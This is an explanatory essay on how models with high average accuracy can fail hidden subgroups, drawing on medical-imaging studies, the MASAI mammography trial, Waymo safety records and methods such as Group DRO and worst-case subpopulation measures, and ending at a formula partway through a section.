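# When hidden clusters of errors should stop the deployment of an accurate AI model

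## How a high average can hide a group the model fails

Developers usually judge a machine-learning model by its average accuracy on test cases with known answers, which they compare with the record of the people or the older system it would replace. Very different patterns of error can produce the same average. The mistakes may be spread evenly over all cases, or most of them may fall on cases with something in common, such as patients with a rare form of a disease or scans from one make of machine. The second pattern is a *concentrated failure*. The affected cases form a *hidden group* if the test data have no label that identifies them, because nobody can then look up the model's accuracy on those cases.

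Much of the evidence comes from medical imaging, where researchers call the problem *hidden stratification*. A label such as "lung cancer" covers several visibly different kinds of tumour, and a model may do well on one kind and badly on another. Hospitals, regulators and AI companies have to decide whether the mere possibility of such a failure should hold back a model that is better on average than what they have.

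### A model that errs on 1.39% of patients

Suppose a model decides whether patients have a disease. Of 100,000 patients, 1,000 belong to a hidden group. The model misdiagnoses 40% of that group and 1% of everyone else. Doctors misdiagnose 3% of all patients and 10% of the group.

| | Patients | Model's errors | Doctors' errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden group | 1,000 | 400 (40%) | 100 (10%) |
| Everyone else | 99,000 | 990 (1%) | 2,900 (2.9%) |
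| All patients | 100,000 | 1,390 (1.39%) | 3,000 (3%) |

The model's *overall error rate*, the share of all cases it gets wrong, is less than half the doctors'. Replacing the doctors with the model would prevent 1,910 errors outside the group but cause 300 more inside it. The group makes up 1% of the patients but accounts for 29% of the model's errors.

If a group makes up a share *p* of all cases, and the model errs at rate *g* inside it and *r* outside it, the overall error rate is *r* + *p*(*g* − *r*). Here that is 1% plus one hundredth of 39 percentage points, or 1.39%. Because the difference in error rates is multiplied by *p*, a small group has little effect on the average. Even if the model were wrong about all 1,000 members, its overall error rate would be only 1.99%, still below the doctors' 3%. No comparison of averages could reveal the problem, and a larger test set without labels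 for the group would only make the estimate of 1.39% more precise.

An accuracy score also treats all errors as equally bad. In *Improving Medical AI Safety by Addressing Hidden Stratification*, Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon imagine doctors and an AI system that each catch 95% of cancers, where 5% of the cancers are an aggressive type that kills quickly if treated late. Doctors spend a disproportionate part of their training on this rare type. A model that learned "cancer" as one category has seen few examples of it, and its training doesn't penalize missing them more than missing other cancers. In the extreme case, a model could find every ordinary cancer, miss every aggressive one, and still score exactly 95%.

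### What the usual measures count

That 95% is a *sensitivity*, the share of true cases a test catches. *Specificity* is the share of healthy cases it correctly clears. Most models produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it counts as positive. A lower threshold catches more disease but raises more false alarms. The *AUC* (area under the curve) doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the chance that the model scores a random true case above a random healthy one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

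Accuracy can be very misleading when most people are healthy. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, trained a model to detect enlarged hearts using a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays. The model was right on 87% of the test images and had a specificity of 0.94, but its sensitivity was 0.47, so it missed more than half of the enlarged hearts. Clustering software sorted the images into 15 groups. In one group, which was associated in the records with men and a high body-mass index, accuracy was 0.89, slightly above the average, but sensitivity was 0.10 (margin of error ±0.10). The model missed about nine in ten enlarged hearts in this group, and ranking the groups by accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

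*Worst-group error* is the highest error rate among a given list of groups. *Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the largest expected error for any value of any listed attribute, excluding groups below a minimum share of the population. The result depends on both the list and the minimum. If a hospital lists only men and women, and the 1,000 patients in the hidden group are spread evenly over the two sexes, the worst-group error in the example is 1.39%, the same as the average. Adding the hidden group to the list raises it to 40%, but setting the minimum share at 2% excludes that group and returns the figure to 1.39%.

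Measuring the groups that do make the list is not simple either. They differ in size and in how common the disease is, and an analyst who checks many of them runs a high risk of false alarms, according to the introduction to *meval* (2025), a statistical toolbox for such measurements.

### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) describes a real case that later researchers often return to. The team examined a model trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. The model looks for 14 conditions, including pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in which air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. A radiologist reviewed the model's mistakes and noticed that the missed cases included many patients without a chest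 drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. Oakden-Rayner, who is a radiologist, then labelled the test images for drains, and the team measured the model's performance again.

The AUC for collapsed lung was 0.87 overall. It was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for patients without one. At a threshold that cleared half of the healthy patients, the model missed 1% of the collapsed lungs with a drain and 15% of those without. When it reported a collapsed lung, it was right 90% of the time in the drain group and 60% in the other. (That last gap may owe something to the numbers in each group, since positive results are less often right where true cases are scarcer. The AUC does not have this weakness.)

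A drain means that a doctor has already found and treated the collapsed lung. An untreated collapsed lung can kill. The model therefore did best on the patients who no longer needed it, and no one could tell this from the overall score.

The neglected group may also have been larger than the original account suggests. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues put the share of collapsed lungs with a drain at 80%. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) lists 1,692 with a drain and 973 without in the same collection's test set, which puts the share at 63%. The lower share fits the published results better. If both groups are compared with the same healthy patients, the overall AUC equals the average of the two group AUCs, weighted by size. A share of 80% gives 0.91 and a share of 63% gives 0.88, while the reported figure is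 0.87. The same calculation for sensitivity gives 0.96 and 0.94, against a reported 0.94. Patients without drains were therefore probably more than a third of the cases, so a high average can hide failures even in a large group.

The finding may not hold for every model. Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, tested a commercial model trained to recognize 124 separate findings, including drains. Its AUC for an ordinary collapsed lung was 0.981, and did not fall by more than 0.05, the study's threshold for a meaningful drop, in patients without a drain. Of the four patient features checked, the largest fall was for patients X-rayed lying down or half upright, and position was the only one of the four that the training labels left out. Labeling the other features may have helped the model, but a collapsed lung is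 also harder to see in that position. The study had only 65 ordinary collapsed lungs without a drain, its test images came from the same population as the training images, and its lead author listed an address at the company that sells the model.

More recent models have the same problem. In *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025) evaluated eight foundation models, which are large models pre-trained on broad data for later adaptation. The best reached an AUC of 0.964 for collapsed lung. On small collapses without a drain, all eight did no better than guessing before fine-tuning, and the best caught 72% afterward. When a drain was visible, the best caught 97% even before fine-tuning. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) compared six models trained on images paired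 with text, and five did better on X-rays with drains.

Pedersen and colleagues trained a simple classifier on top of one of those six models and found a much smaller gap, 0.840 against 0.812. That gap is hard to interpret, because three of the five images they inspected showed a drain but were labelled as having none. The size of the effect evidently varies with the model and its training, and the only model that has clearly avoided it so far is one whose makers had labelled drains.

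A hidden group can also explain a visible gap in performance. Earlier work had shown that models for detecting collapsed lung perform differently on men and women. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that chest drains are not equally common in the two sexes, and that the difference in performance was no longer statistically significant after balancing for drains. A hospital that tried to close the original gap by collecting more X-rays of the worse-served sex might have addressed the wrong cause.

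### Four causes

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues say a group is prone to this kind of failure if it is rare, its labels are poor, its distinguishing signs are subtle, or it lacks a feature that usually accompanies the right answer. They tested rarity and poor labels on CIFAR-100, a standard set of 60,000 everyday pictures in 20 broad classes, each made up of five narrower ones. They trained their model only on the broad classes. Even before they altered the data, its accuracy on the worst narrow class was sometimes more than 30 points below its accuracy on the broad class. Chance alone does not explain this, because the variation in accuracy between narrow classes shrank by two thirds when the researchers shuffled the narrow labels at random.

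To imitate *rarity*, researchers removed three quarters of the dolphin pictures from the training data. Accuracy fell by 14 points on dolphins and by 4 on marine mammals as a whole. To imitate *poor labels*, they gave a quarter of the mountain pictures a random wrong class. Accuracy fell by 17 points on mountains and by 5 on the broad class that includes them.

Medical data show the same problem, though less clearly. In a collection of bone and joint X-rays, only 60% of the cases of degenerative joint disease were originally labeled abnormal. The model's AUC was 0.76 for that disease and 0.91 for abnormalities in general. Rarity cannot explain the gap, because degenerative disease was the most common abnormality the researchers counted. Metal implants were much rarer, and the model recognized them almost perfectly (AUC 0.98), presumably because metal is easy to see on an X-ray.

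A model can miss more cases in a group with *subtle features*, even when its average is high. A model for hip fractures with an AUC of 0.994 detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. It detected 91.1% of one uncommon type of fracture, with 81 cases, and 95.7% of an even rarer type, with 29. Rarity is therefore a warning sign, but alone it is a poor predictor of which groups a model will fail.

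The link between chest drains and collapsed lungs is the *misleading correlation*. The two mostly appear together in the training images, and a plastic tube is far easier to spot than the faint edge of a lung. If nobody has labelled drains separately, a model can score well in training by detecting the tube instead of the disease. The causes also compound one another, because small untreated collapses lack the drain and are so subtle that even radiologists often miss them.

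### Three meanings of "undetectable"

Calling a failing group "undetectable" can mean that developers don't know about it when they test the model, that nobody can recognize its members when the model is in use, or that its errors go unnoticed after release. A decision-maker's remaining options depend heavily on which of these is true.

Some groups are unknown at testing because nobody has thought of the feature that unites them, so nobody has labelled or measured it. Collapsed lungs without drains were one such group until a radiologist looked through the errors. In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) give the example of a model trained on black dogs and white or brown cats. Colour separates the two perfectly, so the model may learn only colour and then label a white dog a cat with high confidence. They call such confident mistakes "unknown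 unknowns", and their method assumes that those caused by biased training data cluster together instead of occurring at random.

The model's confidence matters because a common safeguard, *abstention*, has the model pass a case to a person when its confidence is low. White dogs would never trigger it. A decision-maker facing an unknown group cannot exclude its members, warn them or cap their error rate. They can only pay for a search, keep the model out of uses where an unexpected failure would be grave, or release it gradually. The search may also fail. Lakkaraju and colleagues point out that no algorithm will do better than blind search if nothing in the available data distinguishes the group.

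Developers may know a model's error rate on a group but be unable to tell whether a new patient belongs to it. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* covers 26 breast cancers on which an AI system and human readers had disagreed. The cancers the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those the humans missed. A clinic cannot use this finding to send women with small tumours to a radiologist, because the examination is what finds the tumours. Missing records can cause the same problem. Li and colleagues note that the details of age, equipment and image quality that define groups in a research dataset are often unavailable when a hospital runs the model. Their method tries to estimate these details from the image.

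Here the decision-maker can weigh the harm, hold the model to a standard, demand retraining, or have a doctor read every image as well, but cannot divert only the affected patients. Drains are an easier case because they are visible on the X-ray. Once the problem was known, a hospital could have sent every image without a drain to a radiologist, but those are the patients it would have wanted the model for.

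When a model wrongly clears a patient, the mistake may surface months later at another hospital, or never. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in routine use at a large healthcare organization. All four kept producing predictions as their reliability fell below the level measured before release. Checks against patients' outcomes were slow to show the decline because the outcomes arrived late. Missing inputs and data delays gave earlier warning. But these signals track changes in how a whole system is running, so they would probably miss a small group that the model had failed from its first day.

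Someone who knew of all 1,390 errors in the 100,000-patient example, and knew what to look for, would find 400 of them in 1% of the patients, but someone who heard of only a dozen might think they were unrelated. Being able to withdraw a model helps little if its errors go unnoticed. The decision-maker therefore has to gather the evidence before release or fund follow-up to find the true diagnoses of a sample of patients, including patients the model cleared.

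### The decision and four positions on it

Whoever controls deployment can release the model for every intended use, restrict it to some patients or settings, delay it for further testing, or refuse it. One position is that overall benefit should decide, so a model that makes 1,390 errors should replace doctors who make 3,000 unless its errors do more harm in total. A second is that the model must meet a minimum standard for every group, so fewer errors elsewhere cannot excuse an error rate of 40% among 1,000 people whom doctors fail 10% of the time. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues support a third position, that regulators should not approve a model until somebody has searched carefully for hidden groups, because a standard cannot protect a group that nobody has found. A fourth is that some groups will come to light only in practice, so the model should be released to a limited number of patients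 under close monitoring and used more widely as the results come in.

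## The case for deciding on overall benefit

In the 100,000-patient example, adopting the model causes 300 more errors in the hidden group and prevents 1,910 elsewhere, so 1,610 fewer people get a wrong diagnosis. The harm to patients whom the doctors misdiagnose is just as real as the harm to those the model would misdiagnose, even if the doctors' patients have nothing in common that makes them a group. These totals don't settle whether it is fair to help some people by harming others. But nobody knows who belongs to the hidden group, so on the available information every patient faces a 1.39% risk of error with the model and 3% with the doctors.

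### Weighing missed cases against false alarms

Medical statisticians often use decision curve analysis to avoid treating all errors as equally bad. Vickers and Elkin introduced the method in 2006, according to *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*. The analyst first chooses a *threshold probability*, the lowest chance of disease at which a doctor or patient would want to act. Someone whose threshold for a biopsy is a 10% chance of cancer accepts nine needless biopsies to find one cancer, and so treats a false alarm as one ninth as bad as a missed cancer.

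*Decision curve analysis revisited* gives the derivation. If treating a sick person brings a profit *P* and treating a healthy one a loss *L*, then treating someone whose chance of disease is *p* pays off when *pP* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*. The two sides are equal when the odds of disease, *p*/(1 − *p*), equal *L*/*P*. Those odds are the weight *w* in the formula:

net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × *w*

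Prevalence is the share of patients who have the disease. The first term is therefore the share of all patients whom the test correctly reports as sick, and the second is the share it wrongly reports as sick, scaled down by *w*.

Suppose that 5,000 of the 100,000 patients in the example have the disease, including all 1,000 in the hidden group, who have a rare form of it. The error totals stay the same, but each error is now either a missed case or a false alarm.

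| | Missed cases | False alarms | Net benefit at a 10% threshold | Net benefit at a 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 440 (400 in the group) | 950 | 0.0445 | 0.0451 |
| Doctors | 300 (100 in the group) | 2,700 | 0.0440 | 0.0456 |

The model's sensitivity is 91.2% and its specificity 99%. At a 10% threshold its net benefit is 0.912 × 0.05 − 0.01 × 0.95 × 1/9, or 0.0445. Its lead over the doctors is worth 54 extra cases found per 100,000 patients, with no added false alarms. At a 5% threshold the doctors lead by 48. The two are level when one missed case is as bad as 12.5 false alarms. (A hospital could also make the model report disease at a lower score, which would catch more cases and raise more false alarms.)

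A model that makes fewer than half as many errors as the alternative can still be the worse choice if its errors do more harm. Anyone who wants to decide on overall benefit therefore has to say what kinds of errors the model makes and how much harm each kind does.

### What waiting costs

Delaying the model for further testing can also cause errors. Suppose the hospital sees its 100,000 patients in a year and postpones the model for a year to look for hidden groups. Suppose also that the search succeeds and that, in the hidden group, the repaired model does as well as the doctors. The delay causes 1,610 additional errors and the repair prevents 300 a year, so the hospital must use the repaired model for more than five years to prevent as many errors as the delay caused. If the search finds nothing, there is no repair to offset the errors from the delay.

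The best-known version of this argument is about self-driving cars. In *The Enemy of Good*, a report for the US research institute RAND, Kalra and Groves (2017) compared allowing these cars onto the market when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) gives two examples from the 500 scenarios they modelled. Cars that go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than people, save 1.1 million American lives by 2070, while cars that go on sale in 2040, when they are nearly perfect, save 580,000 by the same year.

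Waiting did not reduce deaths in the long run under any conditions that Kalra and Groves explored. Part of the reason is simply the lost years. The other part is an assumption that the cars improve by driving, so that holding them back also slows their progress. Waiting came close to costing nothing only if the cars improved quickly without widespread use, which the report called implausible. Kalra didn't conclude that regulators should accept any car slightly better than a person, because a backlash after one crash could halt the whole industry. (Kalra's spouse had co-founded a self-driving vehicle company, which according to RAND had no influence on the report.)

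Evidence from driverless cars partly supports this argument. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the US road-safety institute IIHS, reports that robotaxis run by Alphabet's company Waymo had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same four cities, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The study covered about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024 and counted only crashes that people would normally report to the police. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) relays Waymo's own later figure of 841 fewer injury-causing crashes over 271 million miles. Keeping these cars off the road until they were flawless would have led to more injuries.

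But the same record weakens the case for releasing cars at 10%. Waymo's cars got this good while the fleet was still small, which is close to the condition that Kalra and Groves thought implausible. It is also too early to measure how many lives the cars save. American drivers cause about one death per 74 million miles, according to *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024), so human drivers would be expected to cause less than one death in 50 million miles. Koopman and Widen add that a new car full of safety equipment has an advantage over the average car whoever is driving, so some of the benefit may not come from the software.

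Waymo's cars also had a concentrated failure. Some stopped for a school bus but set off again while its red lights were still flashing, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, one of them while a student was crossing. Waymo updated the software in November 2025. Most of the known violations came after that, and a year later the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports. In May 2026, Waymo recalled cars over another cluster of failures, in which they might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026).

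Texas authorities asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts, and the company refused, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The refusal can be defended on the grounds that a suspension would send passengers back to human drivers, who crash more often. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses. In a January 2026 incident examined by the NTSB, the US accident investigator, a Waymo car passed a stopped bus after a remote human assistant answered its prompt incorrectly, and six vehicles passed the bus in all. But a count of violations is hard to interpret without the rate at which human drivers commit them. Someone who cares about total harm should also compare every available option, not only full service and suspension. Keeping the cars away from school buses at pick-up times might have preserved most of the benefit.

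### The Swedish mammography trial

The best medical evidence for deciding on overall benefit comes from MASAI, a randomized trial of AI in breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to one of two kinds of screening. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, AI software sorted the mammograms by risk, and one radiologist read most of them while two read those at high risk. The software also helped the radiologists look for cancers.

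The main outcome was the number of *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening misses and that are found between screening rounds or within two years of the last round.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all women | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Sensitivity, extremely dense breasts | 71.1% | 60% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
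| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers of stage T2 or above (larger tumours) | 38 | 48 |
| Interval cancers of more aggressive subtypes | 43 | 59 |

Hall (2026) reports the figures for dense breasts in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*. Gommers and colleagues found that sensitivity rose consistently across age groups and levels of breast density. It rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ cancers, which have not yet spread into the surrounding tissue.

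The fall in interval cancers is less certain. The researchers designed the trial to rule out an increase of 20% or more. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the control rate, with a confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, which narrowly rules out an increase that large but still allows a modest one. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports an absolute difference of 0.21 per 1,000 women, which is about one fewer interval cancer for every 4,800 women screened.

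About two thirds of the rise in sensitivity comes from finding more cancers at screening, and some of these might have been found at the next round without harm, or never surfaced at all. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, gives the detection rates as 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. If interval cancers, the ones that screening missed, had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, the extra detections alone would have raised sensitivity to 78.4%. The panel thinks the benefit is real, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes.

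Random assignment spreads every group across both arms of a trial, including groups no one has thought of, so any harm to their members counts toward the total. Researchers therefore don't need a list of groups to test whether the software does more good than harm.

Finding out who was harmed is much harder. Researchers can compare only groups they have recorded, and only if those groups are large enough. For triple-negative cancer, an aggressive subtype, Hall reports 12 interval cancers with AI and 16 without, a difference that could easily be chance. Suppose the software had doubled the interval cancers of some rare type from five to ten. The AI arm had about 82 interval cancers in total, and a count of that size typically varies by about nine by chance, so five more would have gone unnoticed.

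A trial also gives no evidence about groups it leaves out. MASAI used one manufacturer's mammography equipment and one AI product at four Swedish sites, and recorded no data on race or ethnicity. The equipment may well matter. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* found the variation its title describes in 22,673 mammograms taken on three manufacturers' machines, although these included only 115 screen-detected cancers.

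### Human blind spots and second readers

Existing care also serves some groups badly. In an Australian screening programme, women with extremely dense breasts were less than 3% of those screened but had a sizeable share of the interval cancers, according to *Assessing the Effect of Breast Density on Screening Performance*. The two radiologists in MASAI's control group also did worse on these women than on others, and AI support raised sensitivity for them by 11 percentage points, compared with 7 overall. Withholding the software because it might fail one group would have left in place a failure that doctors already knew about.

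The overall benefit of a model depends largely on whether it misses the same patients as doctors do. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* covers 46 interval cancers that radiologists had not caught at screening. An AI model gave 17 of them its highest risk score, so it could have helped with more than a third. It gave another 19 a low score, but when radiologists looked at those again, they judged that 12 had shown no sign of cancer at the time. Because the sample leaves out cancers that radiologists caught, it can't show how many of those the model would miss if it replaced them.

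Suppose the hospital in the 100,000-patient example keeps its doctors and follows up every case that either they or the model flags. A patient in the hidden group then goes undiagnosed only if both miss the disease. This happens to 40 people (10% of the 400 whom the model misses) if their mistakes are unrelated, and to 100 if the model misses everyone the doctors miss. As long as the doctors stay as careful as before, the group cannot have more missed cases than it would with the doctors alone. False alarms do increase, from 2,700 with the doctors alone to as many as 3,650.

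Researchers tried this arrangement in ScreenTrustCAD, an earlier breast screening study described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the software's result, and any mammogram above a set risk score went to a joint review, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This worked better than conventional reading. MASAI went further by dropping the second radiologist for most women, but at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. Its results are therefore good evidence for software that supports radiologists, but weak evidence for software that works alone, like the model in the example.

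Two careful radiologists may also be the wrong comparison for a model. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes that screening programmes are short of radiologists while guidelines are extending screening to more age groups. In the MASAI trial, AI support cut the reading workload by 44%. Where patients would otherwise face a long wait or no screening, a model can do a lot of good even if it is no better than a radiologist.

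### When errors differ in severity

Net benefit still gives every missed case the same weight, whether the cancer is slow or aggressive. Critics of overall benefit point out that nobody can choose the right weight for an unidentified group. Even for familiar diseases, the weights are largely a matter of judgement. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* describes the profit and loss behind the formula as unknown in most applications and impossible to measure.

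In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman rejects any single weighted total because it lets safety gains for some people offset losses for others. Koopman imagines that self-driving cars cut American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that every victim is a child on a school crossing, hit by a speeding car that has run a red light. Koopman doesn't expect this to happen, and uses the example mainly to show what the public would refuse to accept. This leaves open whether the public would be right to refuse, since 30,000 more people a year would die without the cars.

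One reply is that the decision-maker only has to judge whether the weight is above the break-even point, not its exact value. If all other errors count equally, the model does more harm than the doctors only if an error in the hidden group is more than about 6.4 times as harmful as one elsewhere (1,910 divided by 300). Refusing the model also involves this judgement, because a hospital that accepts 1,910 errors to prevent 300 has implicitly put the weight above 6.4.

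This reply is weaker than it looks, because the break-even point depends on the type of error. In the version with 5,000 sick patients, the model's advantage comes mostly from fewer false alarms. At a 10% threshold, the model loses its overall advantage once a missed case in the group is 1.2 times as harmful as a missed case elsewhere. If the group's cases involve a rare, aggressive disease, the ratio could easily be higher than that.

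If nobody knows the group's size or error rate, the model and the doctors can be compared only by their total errors. Suppose all 1,390 of the model's errors are severe and all 3,000 of the doctors' errors are mild. The model then does less harm only if a severe error is less than about 2.2 times as bad as a mild one, but a death is far more than 2.2 times as bad as a repeat scan.

A better reply is to measure harm directly. A trial that counts deaths or advanced cancers includes the effects of severe errors without anyone having to choose a weight for them or identify the affected group. The MASAI trial partly did this. Its interval cancers included fewer large tumours and fewer aggressive ones with AI, the opposite of what critics would fear, but the numbers were small and the trial was not large enough to establish a reduction. The case for deciding on overall benefit is therefore strongest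 when a large trial has counted serious outcomes, and weakest when the only evidence is an accuracy score and one kind of error could be hundreds of times worse than another.

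## The case for a minimum standard in every group

Supporters of a minimum standard would judge the model in the 100,000-patient example by its worst-group error, 40% against the doctors' 10%, however many errors it prevents elsewhere. Their usual reason is fairness, but the standard also has a practical advantage for someone who cares only about the total. An average holds for one mix of patients. Suppose a specialist clinic buys the same model, and the hidden group makes up 30% of its patients. The model would misdiagnose 12.7% of the clinic's patients, and doctors about 5.1%. Doctors make fewer errors wherever the group exceeds about 6% of patients. A limit on worst-group error carries over better from one hospital to another, because a model that errs on at most 5% of each group also errs on at most 5% of any mixture of those groups. (This assumes that the error rate within each group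 stays the same.)

To set a minimum standard, a hospital could cap the error rate in every group at, say, 10%, require that no group do worse with the model than with doctors, or limit the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups. The model in the example fails all three tests unless the limits are very loose, but other models pass one and fail another.

### Training against the worst group on a list

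Ordinary training adjusts a model to lower its average *loss*, a number that measures how far its predictions are from the right answers. A group that makes up 1% of the training cases gets 1% of the weight in that average. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied an alternative called Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimization. It looks for the model that minimizes

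max over *g* of E[ℓ(θ; *x*, *y*) | group *g*]

Here θ is the model's adjustable parameters, *x* is a case, *y* is the right answer and ℓ is the loss. The expression is the highest average loss of any group *g* on a list. During training, the software keeps a weight for each group and shifts weight toward the groups with the highest loss.

The best-known test of the method is Waterbirds, a collection that Sagawa and colleagues made by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. A model can therefore score well by using the background instead of the bird, much as a model for collapsed lungs can rely on the chest drain.

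| Training method | Average accuracy | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Group DRO | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Ordinary, strong penalty on large parameters | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty on large parameters | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 93.8% | 6.7% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 93.2% | 86.0% |

Group DRO on its own helped less than one might expect, because a large network can memorize its training pictures. Ordinary training and Group DRO both reached 100% training accuracy in every group, which left almost no worst-group training loss to reduce, yet both did much worse on new pictures from the rarest group. The penalty and early stopping keep the network from fitting the training data perfectly, so it must make some errors. With ordinary training, those errors fell heavily on the worst group, which Group DRO prevented. On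 a collection of celebrity photographs, Group DRO with early stopping raised worst-group accuracy from 41.1% to 88.3%, while average accuracy fell from 94.8% to 91.8%.

The method of Sagawa and colleagues requires a group label for every training case, so it can't target a group that nobody has labelled. Because it doesn't require labels for new cases, it suits a group that developers know about but that nobody can recognize when the model is in use.

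### Groups missing from the list

Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, prove that when a population is divided into two or more groups and Group DRO's list omits one, at least one choice of the missing group leads to one of two outcomes. Either the ordinary model was already the best that Group DRO could find for the listed groups, so the method gains nothing, or Group DRO can produce a model that performs worse on the missing group than the ordinary model would. Ordinary training gives a group with 1% of the cases 1% of the weight, whereas Group DRO gives an unlisted group no weight. The proof does not imply that every missing group suffers.

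In practice a list such as "men and women" covers everybody, so errors on a hidden group count towards the error rates of the listed groups, but the hidden group gets no special protection. If the hidden group in the 100,000-patient example makes up the same share of men as of women, a retrained model that misdiagnosed half of the group and 0.7% of everyone else would lower the error rate for both sexes from 1.39% to about 1.2%, and the hospital would see an improvement for every group on its list.

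The experiments by Gourabathina and colleagues are more encouraging than their theorem. The researchers gave each training method one attribute, such as race, and then measured accuracy in groups they had not given it, such as combinations of race and gender. On a large collection of chest X-rays, accuracy in the worst group was 41.7% with ordinary training and 69.6% with Group DRO, even though Group DRO was given only the patients' race. Group DRO beat ordinary training in all five settings where they tested it with an incomplete list of groups.

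However, the missing groups in these tests were demographic, and most were subdivisions of groups on the list. The results are therefore weak evidence about a group such as collapsed lungs without a drain, which has little to do with race or gender. Protecting the groups also lowered average accuracy on the chest X-rays from 88.6% to 80.9%.

### The worst group of a given size

A hospital can also do without a list, and ask how badly the model might serve any group of a given size. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, define the answer as

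W(α) = max over *Q* of E[μ(*Z*)], with *Z* drawn from *Q*

where

μ(*z*) = E[ℓ(θ(*X*), *Y*) | *Z* = *z*]

*X* is a case, θ(*X*) the model's prediction, *Y* the right answer and ℓ the loss. In the 100,000-patient example, the loss can be 1 for a wrong diagnosis and 0 for a right one, so that an average loss is an error rate. *Z* stands for the features that the hospital has chosen to look at, such as age, race or make of scanner, and μ(*z*) is the average loss among cases with the features *z*. *Q* ranges over every subpopulation that these features can describe and that makes up at least a share α of all cases. (Formally, the whole population must be a mixture *aQ* + (1 − *a*)*Q*′, where *a* is at least α and *Q*′ is everyone else.)

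The maximum equals the average of μ(*Z*) over the worst-served share α of cases, so finding it doesn't require checking each possible group. Investors use the same quantity, called conditional value-at-risk, to describe their worst losses.

Suppose the hidden group in the example is the patients scanned on one old machine, and the hospital records which machine scanned each patient. Then μ is 40% for that machine and 1% for the others. At α = 1%, the worst-served 1,000 patients are the hidden group, so W is 40%. At α = 10%, the worst-served 10,000 patients are the 1,000 in the group and 9,000 others. These patients have 400 + 90 = 490 errors between them, so W is 4.9%. The same calculation works for the doctors if their error rate outside the group is the same for every machine.

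| Share α | Model | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40% | 10% |
| 10% | 4.9% | 3.6% |
| 20% | 2.95% | 3.3% |
| 100% | 1.39% | 3% |

The doctors do better at any α below about 16.5%, and the model does better at any α above it. At 100%, the measure is the overall error rate. Whether the hospital adopts the model therefore depends on α, which can't be chosen by mathematics alone. Li and colleagues suggest basing it on the size of the smallest group that the hospital wants to protect. For patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner, they used 5%, the share of the smallest racial group aged 50 or over.

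Someone who would rather fix the highest acceptable loss, *L*, can turn the question around and ask how small a group can be before the guarantee fails:

α\* = the smallest α for which W(α) ≤ *L*

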